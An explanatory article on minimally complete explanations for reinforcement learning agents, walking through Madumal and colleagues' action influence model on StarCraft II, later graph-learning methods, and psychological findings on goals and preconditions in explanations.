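# Minimally complete explanations for reinforcement learning agents

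## What an explanation of an agent's action has to achieve

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring it reward. A minimally complete explanation of why such an agent took a particular action gives the immediate reason for the action and the goal the action serves, but leaves out the steps in between. Madumal, Miller and colleagues defined the term for reinforcement learning agents in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens* (2020). Their work belongs to explainable AI, the study of how to make AI systems' decisions understandable to the people who deal with them.

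The agent in the running example plays StarCraft II, a strategy game in which players construct buildings, train armies and try to destroy one another's forces. Suppose it builds a supply depot, which a player needs in order to keep a larger army, and a person watching asks why. One answer would list every cause: the agent has one depot, two barracks and 22 units, it has destroyed ten enemy units and seven buildings, and so on for all nine variables of its simplified game, including how each affects the others. The person would have to find the reason in the list. Another answer would be "to get reward", but that is true of every action the agent takes, so it doesn't explain this one. A far better answer would be "more depots allow a larger army, and a larger army can destroy more of the enemy". The difficulty is in defining what makes it better, precisely enough that a program could produce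 such answers for any action.

### The agent and its rewards

At each time step the agent is in some state, for instance the current numbers of depots, barracks and soldiers. It takes an action, the environment passes into a new state, and the agent receives a reward, which is just a number. The agent's policy is the rule that maps states to actions, and learning consists in changing the policy so that it collects more reward over time. Researchers usually write the problem down as a Markov decision process, a tuple (S, A, T, R, γ), where S is the set of states, A the set of actions, T the probabilities of each next state after an action, R the reward function, and γ a discount factor, at least 0 and below 1, that makes later rewards count for less. The agent seeks the policy with the highest expected value of

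r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away still counts for about 35% of its full value (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35), so an action can be right because of something that happens much later. The depot is an example, since it destroys nothing itself. Krajna, Brcic and colleagues (2022), in *Explainability in reinforcement learning*, point to chess and Go, where a move's benefit may appear only many moves later. They give delayed reward as one reason why so few researchers had tried to explain agents of this kind.

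Madumal and colleagues deal with model-free agents. A model-free agent neither knows nor explicitly learns T and R, so it has no description of how the environment works. It learns from experience which actions bring reward. Its policy gives an action for each state, such as building a depot, but not the reason for that action. Answering a why-question also requires claims about what would have happened otherwise, and a policy alone cannot settle those, so the explainer needs a separate account of cause and effect.

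### Causes written as equations

For that account they used the structural causal model, a formalism of the computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl. Exogenous variables take their values from outside the model. Every endogenous variable has a structural equation, which calculates its value from other variables. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via a Causal World Model* (2023) uses "parents" for the variables that enter an equation directly. A causal graph has an arrow from every parent to the variable it helps determine, and the arrows form no loops. A causal chain is a path along those arrows.

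*Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020), which builds on the StarCraft work, illustrates the formalism with a robot that has to bring a user coffee. Six yes-or-no variables describe the situation: whether the robot is in the right place, whether it is wet, whether it has an umbrella, whether it is raining, whether the robot has coffee and whether the user has coffee. The robot can go somewhere, buy coffee, get the umbrella or deliver the coffee. Rain is exogenous, because nothing the robot does affects it. The other five variables are endogenous. The example then needs only one equation:

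user has coffee = (robot has coffee) AND (robot is in the right place)

This can be written as Usr = C × L, where 1 means true and 0 means false. (The paper prints a plus sign, but its text requires both conditions.) If C = 1 and L = 1, the user has coffee. Changing either to 0 makes Usr = 0, so the user has no coffee.

One can also find causes in such a model by changing a value and recomputing. Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, informally states Halpern and Pearl's definition of an actual cause as three conditions: the cause and the effect both occurred; under some other value of the cause, the effect would not have occurred; and the cause contains nothing irrelevant. Whether the robot is wet fails the second condition, because the robot delivers the coffee either way. *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* names the pair C = 1,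 L = 1 as the actual cause. On a strict reading of the third condition, each of the two is a cause by itself, because changing either one is enough to leave the user without coffee. This difference matters little for the robot, but even this model, with a single equation, gives two causes, and somebody still has to decide whether to mention both.

### How people explain things to one another

The explanandum is the thing to explain, such as the agent building the depot. The explanans (Madumal and colleagues write "explanan") is the set of causes the explainer gives for it. The explainee is the person who receives the explanation.

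Miller distinguishes explaining from finding causes. He calls extracting a causal chain and displaying it causal attribution. A person may work out an explanation from the chain, but the explainer has not yet given one, and Miller does not think it reasonable to expect lay users to interpret the chain, however well it is presented. He proposes starting from how people explain things to each other, on which he surveyed more than 250 publications in philosophy, psychology and cognitive science. He extends this to machines by argument rather than from the results of those studies: people attribute human-like traits to artificial agents, so they will probably expect the same sort of explanation from them.

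People select which causes to mention when they explain an event, and this finding bears most directly on the length of an explanation. They rarely give the full cause, and they rarely expect it. The psychologist Denis Hilton drew the causal chain for a story of a few paragraphs about a fatal car accident and found more than 20 events and 30 causes, all of them relevant. People who explain the accident mention only a few. They tend to choose abnormal causes. Asked why the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, they prefer "because of faulty seals" to "because there was oxygen in the atmosphere", although the oxygen was certainly there and the seals were only the likely cause. Oxygen is present at every launch, so it does not count as abnormal.

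An explanation can include only selected information because listeners supply the rest. In an example from Krajna and colleagues, someone asks why a car stopped and is told, "A pedestrian appeared in front of it." The reply leaves out the collision that would have followed, the injuries, and the aim of avoiding them. People who know roads can fill these in, but someone who had never seen traffic would need to be told.

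People also ask why-questions with an alternative in mind. The question has the form "why P rather than Q?", where Q, the foil, is what the questioner expected or would have done, though they often leave it unspoken. Miller, Howe and Sonenberg (2017), in *Explainable AI*, give the example of asking why Mr Jones opened the window. The answer "because he was hot" is true whichever foil the questioner has in mind, but it doesn't always explain what they want to know. It is a good answer if the foil is leaving the window shut, but not if the foil is turning on the air conditioner, since being hot is a reason to do either. It also doesn't explain why Ms Smith, who sat nearer, didn't open the window instead.

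Statistics make poor answers to "why" questions. In Miller's example, a student asks why she received only 50% on an exam, and the teacher replies that most students scored around 50%. The reply may be accurate, but it doesn't give the cause she asked for. Much of what a reinforcement learning agent can offer is also statistical, namely a learned estimate that one action brings more reward on average than another.

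Finally, people fit an explanation to what the listener already knows. In an experiment by Ben Slugoski and colleagues, which Miller describes, participants read a police report about George, who faced an assault charge after a school fight. The report covered both George and the circumstances of the fight. The researchers told each participant that a partner already knew about George, about the circumstances, or about neither, then asked for an explanation of the assault. Participants picked the causes they believed their partner did not know. Krajna and colleagues give the example of a man with lung trouble who lives near a waste incinerator. Someone who knows his address needs to hear what the particles from burning waste do to the lungs, while someone who knows about the particles needs only the address.

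These ideas still guide the field. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024) names contrastive, social and selective as the crucial properties of an effective explanation.

### Too little and too much

The philosopher Paul Grice described conversation as a cooperative activity with rules. His rule about quantity is to give as much information as the exchange requires and no more. An explanation of an agent's action can break this rule by including too little information or too much.

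"It built a depot in order to destroy enemy buildings" is short and true, but it leaves out the army, which a StarCraft player fills in without noticing. Without that link, a newcomer cannot see how a depot destroys anything. *Too much, too little, or just right?* (Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues, 2013) studied such gaps using a system that recommended songs. The study varied the soundness of the explanations (whether they are correct) and their completeness (whether they identify all the underlying causes), then measured how well participants understood the system. According to Miller's summary, explanations that were both sound and complete produced the best understanding but took more effort. Sound but incomplete explanations were the least popular and led to more requests for clarification. The study concluded that completeness mattered more than soundness, but Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues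 later added "don't overwhelm the user" to the principles "be sound" and "be complete". A song recommendation has no long chain of future events behind it, so the result supports fuller explanations of agents only by analogy, and explanations of agents are presumably more likely to overwhelm people.

Surplus detail does some harm even when it is easy to read. Philip Tetlock and Richard Boettger told participants that a student named David studied either 3 or 31 hours a week and asked them to predict his grades. Participants who also received irrelevant facts about David made less extreme predictions, giving higher grades to the David who studied 3 hours and lower grades to the one who studied 31. In a later experiment, the researchers told participants that the facts were chosen at random from David's history, and the effect disappeared. The irrelevant facts probably affected predictions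 because listeners assume that a speaker mentions things for a reason. If so, a variable included only for thoroughness will weaken the effect of the variables that matter.

People tend to prefer explanations with fewer causes, sometimes even when a more complicated one is more probable, so their preferences are not a safe guide to how long an explanation should be. *How Much Detail Should a Training Data Explanation Include?*, a study of explanations of training data rather than of agents, found that participants preferred summaries because they felt comfortable with them, and it warns that this comfort does not show the summaries to be adequate. Participants given the full detail all at once did not consistently write better critiques than those given summaries. Participants who could open the same detail bit by bit took in far more of it, at a mental load comparable to that of the summaries,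 so some of the load comes from how the detail is delivered rather than how much there is.

Explainers therefore face a trade-off. Each causal link they add makes it less likely that the explainee lacks the one that matters, but more likely that the explainee overlooks it among the others. Whether a link is missing or superfluous depends on what the explainee already knows, so the causal chain alone is not enough to settle the balance. Madumal and colleagues acknowledge this and then assume that they know nothing about the explainee, which lets them define a single rule for everyone.

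An explainer has to make a series of choices, and the early ones limit the later ones. It first chooses which causes to put in the model, since no later step can recover a cause that the model lacks. In the method of Madumal and colleagues, a person has to supply the causal graph beforehand, which they count as a weakness. The explainer then chooses which causes on the chain to mention. That choice depends on the alternative the questioner has in mind, which a bare "why?" leaves open. According to Miller, reading the question by default as "why do this rather than not do it?" leads back to listing every cause. The explainer then has to work out whom it is addressing and what that person knows.

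The last step is to check whether the explanation worked, for example by asking people to predict what the agent will do next. Researchers have often skipped this step. Miller and colleagues found 17 papers on explainable AI in the reading list of a 2017 workshop on the subject. Three were reviews or position papers with nothing to test. Of the other 14, four based their evaluation on data from studies of human behaviour.

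## Building a causal model of what the agent's actions do

The structural causal model in the coffee example doesn't include the agent's actions, so Madumal and colleagues added them. In their action influence model, each arrow in the causal graph is labeled with an action and applies only when the agent takes that action. In StarCraft, for example, barracks increase the size of an army only when the agent uses them to train soldiers.

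The model is a pair (Sₐ, F). The signature Sₐ = (U, V, R, A) contains the exogenous variables U, the endogenous variables V, the range of values R for each variable (not the reward function, which is also written R) and the actions A. F is the set of structural equations, with a separate equation for each action that affects an endogenous variable. The reward variables are those with no outgoing arrows. To explain a particular decision, the program sets every state variable to its current value, after which the exogenous variables have no effect.

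### The StarCraft II graph

The simplified game has four actions: build a supply depot, build barracks, train an offensive unit, and attack. Six of the nine state variables are counts of workers, supply depots, barracks, the agent's army units ("ally units"), destroyed enemy units and destroyed enemy buildings. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Puiutta and Veith, 2020), which reproduces the graph, lists the other three as the health of the ally units, their location and the enemy's location.

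An arrow runs from workers to supply depots, with the label "build a supply depot". Depots and barracks each have an arrow to ally units, and both of these carry the label "train". Arrows for attacking lead from ally units to destroyed units and destroyed buildings, where the graph ends. The causal chain for building a depot is therefore

supply depots → ally units → [destroyed units, destroyed buildings]

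The chain for building barracks differs only in its first variable. The program finds a chain with a depth-first search, which starts at the variable that the action changes directly and follows each path of arrows to its end.

### Learning the equations

The graph shows which variables affect which, but not by how much. The program estimates the size of each effect from data recorded during the agent's training. It stores each step as a record of the state, the action, the reward and the next state, then fits the structural equations to small random batches of these records. Each equation is a separate regression that predicts a variable from its parents in the graph.

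The program uses each stored step to update only the equations for the action the agent took. If the agent built a depot, the program adjusts only the equation that predicts depots from workers. Without this restriction, the program would also fit the equation for training soldiers to steps on which the agent trained none.

Take the equation for ally units under the training action, whose parents are depots (S) and barracks (B). All the coefficients and outcomes in this example are invented. Suppose the equation so far is

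ally units = 4 + 5S + 8B

and the agent, with one depot, two barracks and 22 units, trains soldiers. The equation predicts 4 + 5 + 16 = 25 units, but the agent ends up with 26. The error is 1. Gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.1 raises each coefficient by 0.1 × error × the value it multiplies, so the constant becomes 4.1, the coefficient of S becomes 5.1 and that of B becomes 8.2. The prediction for the same state is now 4.1 + 5.1 + 16.4 = 25.6, which is closer. The equation also covers states the agent isn't in. With three depots instead of one, it predicts 35.8 units.

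That last figure shows how crude a linear fit can be. In the game, depots limit the size of the army and barracks produce it, so extra depots don't enlarge the army when the barracks can't fill the existing ones. Madumal and colleagues call linearity a strong assumption and list it as a limitation of their study with 120 participants. But they set out to build only an approximation good enough to explain individual decisions, not an accurate simulator.

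### Predicting the agent's next action

The researchers tested whether the equations were good enough by using them for task prediction, which here means that a program predicts the agent's next action. They reasoned that a model too inaccurate for this would also be useless to a person.

For each equation, the algorithm predicts the variable's next value from the current state and takes the absolute difference from the present value. It returns the action whose equation gives the largest difference. In the invented example, suppose building a depot would raise depots from 1 to 2, building barracks would raise barracks from 2 to 3, and attacking would raise destroyed units from 10 to 12 and destroyed buildings from 7 to 8. Training soldiers would raise ally units from 22 to 25.6. This difference of 3.6 is the largest, so the algorithm predicts that the agent will train soldiers.

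This assumes that the agent takes whichever action has the biggest impact, which Madumal and colleagues admit is an approximation. It seems a rather rough one, because the printed algorithm doesn't rescale the differences, so a variable that runs into the hundreds will usually outweigh one that never passes ten. A good action may also change very little at first.

The method was tested in StarCraft II and five standard benchmark tasks, and its accuracy was measured over 100 episodes after training. The results date from 2019–2020.

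| Domain | State variables / actions | Linear regression | Decision tree | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 4 / 2 | 83.8% | 81.6% | 86.0% |
| MountainCar | 3 / 3 | 69.7% | 57.8% | 69.6% |
| Taxi | 4 / 6 | 68.2% | 74.2% | 67.9% |
| LunarLander | 8 / 4 | 68.4% | 63.7% | 72.1% |
| BipedalWalker | 14 / 4 | 56.9% | 56.4% | 56.7% |
| StarCraft II | 9 / 4 | 94.7% | 91.8% | 91.4% |

Random guessing would be right half the time in CartPole but about one time in six in Taxi, so 68% in Taxi is arguably the better result. Madumal and colleagues give no score for always guessing the agent's most common action, which could be high in StarCraft if the agent does one thing most of the time. They attribute the StarCraft result to the game's clear causal structure. Neural networks gained little accuracy over linear regression and took longer to train (3.33 seconds against 0.144 in StarCraft).

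BipedalWalker, a simulated two-legged robot, came last. The agent chooses how hard to drive each joint on a continuous scale, and a model with a separate equation for each action can't represent infinitely many actions. In *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Madumal and colleagues also acknowledge a more general reason for errors, which is that the equations describe the environment and not the agent's choice.

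### What a wrong graph does

All of this depends on the hand-drawn graph, which *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also identifies as the shortcoming of this line of work. Madumal and colleagues defend the choice by arguing that causal directions are much easier to write down than an environment's dynamics are to learn, and that the directions can be tested against data. The first argument is plausible for nine variables of a well-known game, but testing the directions against data is less reassuring than it sounds.

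If the person forgets the arrow from depots to ally units, depots have no outgoing arrows and so become a reward variable by definition. The only explanation the program can then give for building a depot is that having depots is the goal. The same mistake distorts explanations of other actions. If the invented equation above (4 + 5S + 8B) were exactly true, and the agent had always kept one depot for every two barracks, a regression without S would learn 4 + 10.5B, overstating the effect of each barracks as 10.5 units instead of 8. It would still predict every stored step perfectly, so prediction accuracy would not reveal the error until the agent changed the ratio of depots to barracks.

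If the graph contains an unnecessary arrow, the regression may give it a coefficient close to zero. But the program takes the causal chain from the graph without using the coefficients, so the irrelevant variable still appears in the complete explanation of every action whose chain passes through it.

The same problem arises in root-cause analysis, which uses causal graphs to trace faults in a system. *Beyond Conditional Independence* (2026) proves that a graph with too few links can exclude the true set of causes, while one with too many can admit sets that the true graph rules out. *A Unified Approach to Interpretable Causal Root Cause Attribution* (2026) simulates changes in revenue with data in which the causes of revenue influence one another, then assumes a graph without those links. Both methods it compares picked the wrong causes, and a software test designed to reject bad graphs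 did not reject this one. Data can sometimes expose a wrong graph, but a graph that passes such a test may still be wrong.

Learning the graph from data doesn't automatically solve this. *Causal Explanations of Structural Causal Models* (2021) applied a learning method that assumed linear relationships to data on age, diet, health and mobility with nonlinear relationships. The method added one link and reversed the sign of another, which changed the resulting explanations considerably.

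### Learning the graph from the agent's experience

*Explainable Reinforcement Learning via a Causal World Model*, by Zhongwei Yu, Jingqing Ruan and Dengpeng Xing, replaces the hand-drawn graph with one built by a program. The method begins with a single graph for all actions, in which the action is a variable. Arrows run only from the current state and action to the next state, or to outcomes such as a crash. The direction of every arrow therefore follows from the order of events, and the program only has to determine which arrows exist.

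The program uses conditional independence tests to determine which arrows to draw. Each test checks whether the earlier variable carries information about the later one when all the other current variables and the action are held fixed. For instance, game time and the number of depots correlate strongly because both rise during the game. But if one already knows how many depots there are and that the agent is building another, game time gives no further information about how many there will be next, so the program draws no arrow. The method assumes that variables in the next state don't influence one another within a step, and that the independences in the data reflect the causal structure and not coincidence.

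The program then has to recover what made the action influence model useful, namely that different links matter for different actions. It trains a neural network for each variable, and the network weighs the variable's parents according to the action. The weight of parent i is

αᵢ = exp(kᵢ · q) / (1 + Σⱼ exp(kⱼ · q))

Here q is a list of numbers that the network computes from the action, kᵢ is a learned list for parent i, and the sum runs over all the parents in the current state. The 1 in the denominator leaves a share of the weight for the action. Suppose, with invented numbers again, that a variable has two parents and the exponentials are 6 and 1. The parents' weights are then 6/8 = 0.75 and 1/8 = 0.125, and the action gets the remaining 0.125. The program keeps a parent only if its weight exceeds a threshold τ. With τ = 0.2, it leaves the second parent out of explanations of this action,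 though it may include that parent for another action. The action can be continuous because it is an input to the network and doesn't select an equation from a list.

To produce a chain, the program simulates future steps with the model and the agent's policy, links the variables across those steps, and keeps the paths that lead from the current state to a reward. Besides applying the threshold, the program shortens the chain by omitting first-step links to any variable that the chosen action can't affect. The explainee can also shorten it by asking about only some of the rewards. Stricter independence tests make the graph sparser but reduce accuracy somewhat.

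Yu and colleagues tested the method in a small artificial environment with five state variables, four actions, known causal links and built-in misleading correlations. The method classified 99.3% of the links correctly. Accuracy was 97.0% when they split the data by action and learned a separate graph for each, and 90.0% when they used the attention weights alone, without independence tests.

In Build-Marine, a StarCraft II exercise in which the agent has 15 minutes to produce as many soldiers ("marines") as possible, the version using attention alone gave game time a weight of about 0.78 as a cause of the number of depots. Its explanation was, in effect, that there would be four depots because the clock stood at 140. Adding the independence tests removed this link. The program also found that barracks require a depot, a rule of the game that does not appear on the depot's chain in the hand-drawn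 graph.

However, the program missed the fact, known to every StarCraft player, that more workers bring in more money. Yu and colleagues attributed this to the agent, which had not tried building extra workers often enough for the data to show the effect. In LunarLander, where the agent lands a spacecraft, the program found no causes for whether the craft comes to rest, and they concluded that resting was not an important consideration for the policy. That inference is doubtful, because the data gave the program too few chances to find a cause. An arrow may be missing from a learned graph because there is no effect or because the agent never produced the evidence for one.

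Even a sparse graph can produce a long explanation. In one Build-Marine example, the complete explanation for building depots covers four steps and lists seven changes: depots increase, money falls, barracks increase, money recovers, barracks increase again, money changes again, and finally marines go from 0 to 6.

### Newer approaches

More recent work has moved away from the action influence model in different ways. *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a model trained alongside the policy to predict the next state. The model then ranks state variables by how much small changes in them alter the prediction. In CartPole and LunarLander, the rankings matched what experts would expect and varied 82% less than random rankings, though random rankings are a weak baseline.

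In *Learning Nonlinear Causal Reductions to Explain Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Kekić, Schneider and colleagues (2025) handle continuous actions by adding a small random shift to each one before the agent carries it out and recording how the total reward changes. From this they learn a model with just two variables, a cause and the total reward. The cause summarises the features of the states and actions that best account for the change in reward. They tested the method on a pendulum and a robot that plays table tennis. The shifts provide evidence that the agent's usual policy would not produce, and Build-Marine lacked this kind of evidence. The model explains why a policy tends to succeed or fail, but not why the agent took a particular action.

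In *CausalXRL*, Zhang, Papenhausen and Mueller (2026) object to tying arrows to actions. In a strategy game with many units, they argue, an arrow from attacking units to the enemy's base is always present because attacking is what those units do, so a viewer learns little from it beyond what the screen already shows. Their graph instead links counts of each type of unit. For every ordered pair of variables, the program fits a model that predicts the change in one from the value of the other, with the remaining variables held fixed. It draws an arrow only if the middle 95% of the estimated effects lies entirely above or entirely below zero. They include elapsed time in the fitting to avoid the kind of false link that appeared in Build-Marine, but hide elapsed time from the graphs people use to examine a particular situation.

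With 14 variables from MicroRTS, a simpler strategy game, this took 0.5 seconds, against 20.9 and 7.4 seconds for two standard algorithms that use independence tests. The comparison doesn't include the method of Yu and colleagues, which tests each possible arrow only once and so avoids much of the computation. The learned graphs predicted the agent's actions more accurately than an ordinary decision tree in MicroRTS (86.0% against 80.3%), but less accurately in CartPole (91.4% against 94.1%). Zhang and colleagues tested only situations in which the graph contained a cause for the action, so these figures can't be compared with those from 2020.

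Their graphs can also contain loops. In one MicroRTS situation, more ranged units meant fewer heavy units, and more heavy units meant fewer ranged ones, because the agent was choosing between them. One of the eight strategy-game experts who tried the system found this loop confusing until the experimenter explained it. Loops are also a problem for the 2020 definitions, because a chain that circles back may never reach a variable without outgoing arrows.

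All of these graph-learning methods need people to choose the variables. StarCraft's interface provides hundreds of variables for Build-Marine, and Yu and colleagues reduced them to six by hand because causal discovery could not handle the full set. Zhang and colleagues asked experts to nominate variables and list this reliance on experts as a limitation of their method.

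## Cutting the causal chain to the immediate reason and the goal

With a graph and a set of equations, the program can write out everything an action leads to. Madumal and colleagues call this a complete explanation. For an action a, they define it as the tuple

(Xᵣ = xᵣ, Xₕ = xₕ, Xᵢ = xᵢ)

where each capital letter is a list of variables and each small letter gives their values. Xₕ contains the head node, which is the variable the action changes directly. Xᵣ contains the reward variables at the end of the causal chain, and Xᵢ contains every variable in between. The values describe the game at the moment the agent acts. They aren't forecasts of what the action will achieve.

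The depth-first search collects these variables. For building a depot, it goes from supply depots to ally units and on to destroyed units, then returns to ally units and follows the remaining arrow to destroyed buildings. In the game state that the paper uses as its example, the complete explanation is

supply depots = 1, ally units = 22, destroyed units = 10, destroyed buildings = 7

An explanation is "complete" here only in the sense that it contains every variable between the action and its rewards. It leaves out the other conditions needed for the action to lead to those rewards. For example, barracks also help determine the size of the army, but the search never reaches them because it only moves forward from depots.

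### The rule for cutting

In a large graph, a complete explanation could overwhelm the explainee, so Madumal and colleagues define a shorter one. The minimally complete explanation is the tuple

(Xᵣ = xᵣ, Xₕ = xₕ, Xₚ = xₚ)

A minimally complete explanation keeps the head node and the reward variables, but replaces the intermediate variables Xᵢ with Xₚ, which contains only those on the chain that have an arrow directly into a reward variable.

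Madumal and colleagues start from the idea that the goal is the most important thing to mention when explaining an action. The agent's goal is reward, but reward is only a number, which means little to a listener. The variables just before it can stand in for the goal because they are the immediate causes of the reward and show what the agent has to bring about to earn it. A goal alone gives only a long-term motive, so Madumal and colleagues add the head node as the immediate reason for the action.

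This reasoning fits a graph whose last node is a score. The StarCraft graph ends in destroyed units and destroyed buildings, which make sense as goals without the variable before them. The text template in the paper's example explanation labels these two reward variables "the goal", which makes the army a means to it. The definition therefore keeps the army for a reason that doesn't apply in this graph, but keeping it happens to help because the army is the link a newcomer needs.

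The paper also states the rule informally, as keeping the first and last arrows of the chain and the variables at both ends of each. On a long chain, this differs slightly from the formal definition. If the chain starts at the head node, the informal rule keeps the second variable, where the first arrow ends, but the formal definition leaves it out. The examples below follow the formal definition.

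### A chain of three levels and a chain of six

Suppose someone asks, "Why build supply depots?" The head node is supply depots, the reward variables are destroyed units and destroyed buildings, and ally units is the only variable on the chain with an arrow into either reward variable. The chain contains only these four variables, so the minimally complete explanation is the same as the complete one.

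The rule doesn't shorten the chains for the agent's other actions either. The chain for building barracks is just as long. The chain for training soldiers starts at ally units, which is both the head node and the variable before the reward, and attacking changes the reward variables directly. An experiment that uses explanations drawn from this graph therefore can't show whether cutting the chain helps.

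A longer chain is needed to see the rule at work. Imagine a more detailed graph of the same game, in which the agent trains a worker and the only reward variable is destroyed buildings:

workers (12) → income (600) → barracks (2) → ally units (22) → destroyed units (10) → destroyed buildings (7)

Workers bring in money, which pays for barracks. Barracks produce soldiers, who destroy the enemy's units, and an enemy without units can't defend its buildings. The complete explanation lists all six variables. The minimally complete explanation is

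workers = 12, destroyed units = 10, destroyed buildings = 7

The shortened explanation leaves out income, barracks and the army: "The agent trained a worker to have more workers, because destroying enemy units lets it destroy enemy buildings." An experienced player can fill in the missing steps, but a newcomer might reasonably conclude that workers do the fighting.

### Consequences of cutting by position

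The rule has practical advantages. It needs no information about the person receiving the explanation and no further training, and it gives the same answer every time. The explanation never contains more than three variables, however many steps an unbranched chain has.

Cutting the chain limits its depth but not the number of branches. Suppose the graph counted eight kinds of fighting unit separately instead of grouping them as ally units, and each kind could destroy both units and buildings. All eight would have arrows into the reward variables, so the minimally complete explanation for building a depot could contain 1 + 8 + 2 = 11 variables, although the chain would still be only three levels deep. The definition offers no way to rank the eight and mention only the most important, so someone who wanted to know why the agent built a depot would again have to search through a list.

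The rule also doesn't account for whether the explainee can work out what is missing. In the six-level chain, it keeps the link from destroying the enemy's units to destroying its buildings, which a newcomer could probably guess, but drops the links from workers to income and from income to barracks, which a newcomer needs to know to understand the action. *Unifying inference and selection in causal attribution* (2026) points out that researchers have mostly studied how people infer causes separately from how they select which causes to mention, although explaining an event in real life involves both. The 2020 definition covers only selection. The 2026 paper's experiment, with 215 participants, used situations in which people may have to infer the state of some variables from the outcome. An explainee given a shortened chain has a similar task, because they have to reconstruct the middle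 from the two ends.

Madumal and colleagues were aware of the problem. When they introduce structural causal models, they describe an explanation as the causes that the explainee doesn't already know. They couldn't apply that description because they assumed that they know nothing about the explainee. They write that they use this rule for choosing the intermediate variables because it is simple, and that other rules are possible, including ones based on the explainee's knowledge.

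Cutting the chain this way also makes the explanation depend on how finely the graph is divided. Suppose someone adds a variable to the StarCraft graph, damage dealt, between ally units and the two reward variables. The game and the agent are unchanged, but damage is now the variable just before the reward. The explanation for building a depot becomes "more depots, more damage, more destroyed units and buildings", which omits the army, the link that made the original explanation work. Merging two variables could just as easily improve a bad explanation.

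The word "minimal" can mislead here. In mathematics, a minimal set is usually one from which nothing can be removed without breaking some condition, such as being enough to prove a result. The 2020 definition has no such condition. It selects variables by their position on the chain, so an explanation can satisfy it while including variables the explainee doesn't need and omitting others they do need.

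### Goals and preconditions

The case for putting the goal first rests on a single 1997 article by the psychologists John McClure and Denis Hilton, which Madumal and colleagues cite as showing that the goal matters most in explaining actions. But the article's subtitle is "When preconditions are better explanations than goals". A precondition is something that must be true before a person can carry out an action, such as having the money to pay for it.

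The research began with a study by John Leddo and colleagues, which Miller describes, and its result did favor goals. Participants judged possible explanations of "Fred went to the restaurant". They rated "Fred was hungry" as more likely than "Fred had money in his pocket", and the two together as more likely still, although a combination of two facts can't be more probable than either fact alone.

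According to Miller's summary, McClure and Hilton also found that people tend to rate the combination as more probable. But when asked which explanation was best, participants preferred the goal alone for normal, expected actions. The exceptions were extreme cases in which the precondition was unlikely to be true. If Fred had gone to the most expensive restaurant in the country, having enough money would presumably explain more than being hungry, since almost everyone gets hungry but few people could pay the bill.

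McClure, Densley and colleagues (2001), in *Constraints on equifinality*, tested whether controllability explains the difference. "Equifinality" is the idea that someone with a goal will reach it by one route or another, so an observer needs to know only the goal. Participants judged how well goals and preconditions explained moderate and extreme desirable events, and rated how controllable and how probable the events were. They judged goals to be better explanations of the moderate events, but preconditions to be as good or better for the extreme ones. They also saw the extreme events as less controllable, and the more controllable an event seemed, the better they thought the goal explained it. The paper concludes that equifinality may hold only where the preconditions are easy to obtain.

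The difficulty of an action also affects what people ask. In *When people explain difficult actions, is the causal question how or why?*, McClure, Hilton and colleagues (2001) varied difficulty by describing the people who performed an action as rich, poor, or neither. When rich people did something that required substantial resources, participants asked more "why" questions and gave more explanations based on goals. When poor people did it, participants asked more "how" questions and gave more explanations based on preconditions. Madumal and colleagues' program accepts only "why?" and "why not?" questions, so it can't respond to someone who is surprised that the agent could do something at all.

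These studies support the 2020 definition for easy, routine actions and count against it for difficult ones, and StarCraft has plenty of both. An agent with a large income can easily build its tenth depot, so the interesting part of the explanation is its goal. But a player can't build barracks without a depot. If the agent has been unable to build barracks for a while and then builds them, the natural answer to "why did it build barracks now?" is that it finally had a depot. Neither the minimally complete explanation nor the complete one can give this answer. Both start at the variable the action changes and trace its effects, while preconditions come before the action, so keeping more of the middle of the chain wouldn't help.

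In this game, all the chains in the graph that Madumal and colleagues drew end in the same two reward variables. The goal "to destroy enemy units and buildings" therefore applies equally to training soldiers and building depots, and it can't explain why the agent chose one over the other. The head node has to explain that choice. A goal is more informative when an agent pursues several goals and different actions serve different ones.

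Goals may also be the wrong thing to mention when an action fails. Leddo and colleagues found that for failed or uncompleted actions, participants preferred a single cause, either a goal or a precondition, to both together. The psychologist Tania Lombrozo argues that people don't intend to fail, so a failure isn't directed at a goal and is better explained by how it came about than by intentions. If the agent attacks and loses its whole army, the definition still produces an explanation in terms of destroying enemy units and buildings. That may answer why the agent attacked, but it doesn't explain the loss, which is probably what prompted the question.

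Preconditions matter again if an explanation is meant to help someone predict what will happen. Boonzaier, McClure and Sutton (2005), in *Distinguishing the effects of beliefs and preconditions*, studied cases in which a person's beliefs about their own abilities sometimes contradicted the facts. Observers relied on the person's beliefs to judge which goals the person had, but mainly on whether the preconditions actually held to predict whether the person would accomplish the action. If people treat agents the same way, an explainee who knows only the goal lacks the information they would normally use to judge whether the agent can achieve it.

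There is better support for giving an immediate reason as well as the goal. Joost Broekens and colleagues, whose work Miller also describes, wrote three procedures for explaining the actions of programs with explicit beliefs, goals and plans. One gave the goal of the action, another gave the condition that made it possible, and the third gave the program's next action. People found the goal the most suitable explanation when a single action was enough to achieve it. When the action was part of a longer sequence, they also valued knowing the next action. The 2020 definition offers something similar, although a head node such as "more depots" is an immediate result rather than a next action. A later method by Madumal and colleagues does name a future action.

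### Which causes people choose from a chain

Other psychologists have studied causal chains directly. In most of this work, people explain an outcome by what led to it, whereas Madumal and colleagues explain an action by what it will lead to. *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* notes that a distal cause in psychology lies far in the past, while the paper uses "distal" for a future action. The psychological findings therefore apply to agents only indirectly.

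Hilton, McClure and Sutton (2010), in *Selecting explanations from causal chains*, found that people tend to prefer the most recent cause when one physical event leads to another. If the earlier cause is a human action, they instead trace the outcome back through the recent cause to that action. A second experiment compared two possible reasons for these preferences, covariation (roughly how strongly the outcome depends statistically on the cause) and sufficiency (how far the cause is enough to produce the outcome). Sufficiency was more closely related to people's choices and partly accounted for the preference for human actions over physical causes.

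For the question "why did the enemy lose its buildings?", these results favor the two ends of the six-level chain. Destroying the defenders is the most recent cause, and training a worker is a deliberate action, at least if people see the agent as acting deliberately. The steps in between (income, barracks and the army) have neither advantage. This is the best argument from psychology for cutting out the middle, though it concerns what people prefer to hear, not whether they understand the chain afterwards.

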